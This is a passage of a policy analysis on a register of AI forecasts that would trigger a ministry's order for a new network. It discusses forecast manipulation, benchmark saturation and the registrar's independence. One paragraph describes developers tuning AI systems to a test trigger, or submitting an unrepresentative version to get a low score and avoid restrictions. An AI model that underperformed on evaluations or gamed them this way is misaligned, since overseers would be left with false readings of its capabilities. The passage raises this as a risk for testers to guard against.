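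Modellers can also adjust a forecast to land on the side of the threshold they want. Scoring them on accuracy hardly discourages this. If a modeller believes the probability is 17% but reports 21%, the expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0016 (0.04²), from 0.1411 to 0.1427. Forecasts that cluster just above or just below 20%, or inputs that change shortly before a count without any new data, would be evidence of such adjustments. If a model consists of code, the registrar can run it in place of the modeller, with inputs that the modeller fixes a month earlier. The ministry can reduce the temptation by replacing the single large decision with steps, such as site work at 15% and the full order at 25%.

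Developers can similarly tune their AI systems to a measured trigger, or submit an unrepresentative version for testing. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta entered a specially tuned version of its AI system Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking, and that this version differed substantially from the one it released. Meta wanted a high score, but a developer facing restrictions would want a low one. The tester should therefore choose which version to test, and compare the results with what users later get the system to do.

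Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Optimistic AI forecasts can similarly attract money and talent that speed up development, while pessimistic ones can reduce investment.

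The ministry's rule could create a feedback loop. Suppose the models' forecast probability is 30% and the ministry orders the new network. The modellers then forecast attacks on that stronger network and lower their figure to 8%, so the ministry cancels the order. The old network stays, and the forecast returns to 30%. Clause 1 avoids this by tying the question to the network as it stood on one date. To check for other ways the policy influences the forecasts, the registrar can ask for two forecasts, one if the ministry orders the network and one if it doesn't. A large gap would be a warning of such influence, and the modellers should explain it. The registrar should later score only the forecast for the choice the ministry made, since nobody will learn what would have happened otherwise.

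A test can stop being informative while the rule that depends on it is still in force. MMLU, a set of expert-level questions from 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and many leading AI systems have since bunched in the high 80s. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, which is shorter than the three-year life of the sample rule. Early signs of saturation include bunched scores, widening error ranges, and warnings like METR's about its longest tasks. The tester should have a harder replacement ready and run both tests on the same AI systems for a while, so that the ministry can work out the equivalent trigger on the new test. Evidence from use outside the laboratory would help too. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*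 reports that the EU's AI Office discussed using such evidence to monitor AI systems after release.

Reviews can also fall behind progress. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if AI systems become transformative in the late 2020s, and suggest tracking many indicators in real time. With a four-month doubling time, task length grows nearly threefold between the ministry's half-yearly counts. The ministry's 24-month horizon also leaves no time to check the count and sign the contract. If those steps take three months, the network could be three months late, so the question should use a 27-month horizon. A registrar can tell that reviews are falling behind when most models in the count predate the latest AI systems, or when the events in Schedule 3 happen faster than it can rerun the models.

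Counting more often makes it more likely that noise will start the order. If each count has a 5% chance of passing by accident, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one false start in a year is about 10% with two counts and 46% with monthly ones. Forecasts change slowly, so the real difference would be smaller. A sensible compromise is to update the indicators continuously but hold formal counts only on the fixed dates and after listed events.

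### Who could run the register

The ministry is a poor choice, because it would have to pay for the network and take the blame for an attack. AI developers have the best data but also the strongest interest in the result. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also want the work to be based in several places, such as universities, governments and international partnerships, so that it continues if one of them withdraws.

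The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that an AI developer must assign to its staff: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A government could divide the work on the register similarly. A parliamentary committee would oversee the rule, the ministry would own the decision, the registrar would maintain the models and run the counts, and an outside auditor would check the registrar. Some participants in the workshop thought developers should supply baseline risk models for outsiders to challenge. Jackson and colleagues add that no organisation should provide services to a modeller and later audit the same model, and list randomly assigning auditors as one way to reduce conflicts of interest.

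A national statistics office or a government AI security institute could act as registrar. In the EU, the AI Office already collects some of the evidence. In November 2026, it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory forum (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The AI Act's scientific panel could review the models. Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have proposed an international body for monitoring AI safety, which could host a register shared between countries. The EU backs the proposal, while the United States opposes international regulation (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

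An international host would face its own pressures. Workshop participants liked the example of the IPCC but noted that its reliance on consensus exposes it to governments that prefer low estimates of risk. A smaller body could act faster, though it might struggle to win trust or obtain information. A register has an advantage here because it doesn't need consensus on a single forecast. It can publish every model's forecast, and the policy rule can set how to count them. Governments could still argue over which models to admit and how to group them.

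To be independent, the registrar needs a separate office, and neither it nor its staff should hold shares in AI developers or in firms that might build the network. Parliament should fix its budget for the life of the rule and appoint its head for longer than a minister usually serves. Forecasters are harder to separate from the industry, because a ban on all ties would leave few models. The register can at least list those ties and keep related models in one group. Official standards are still developing even for the people who test AI systems. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts in June to advise on the qualifications and independence that external evaluators should have.

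The registrar would also need data that only developers hold, such as the results of internal tests and the share of research their AI systems carry out. The workshop's participants suggested giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies and legally protecting people who report a risk in good faith. They also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports that companies hesitate to send directly to their regulator. These arrangements encourage disclosure, but a developer could still withdraw its data after an unwelcome count. The law should give the registrar a right to the data it needs, so that its access doesn't depend on staying on good terms with the companies whose progress it reports.
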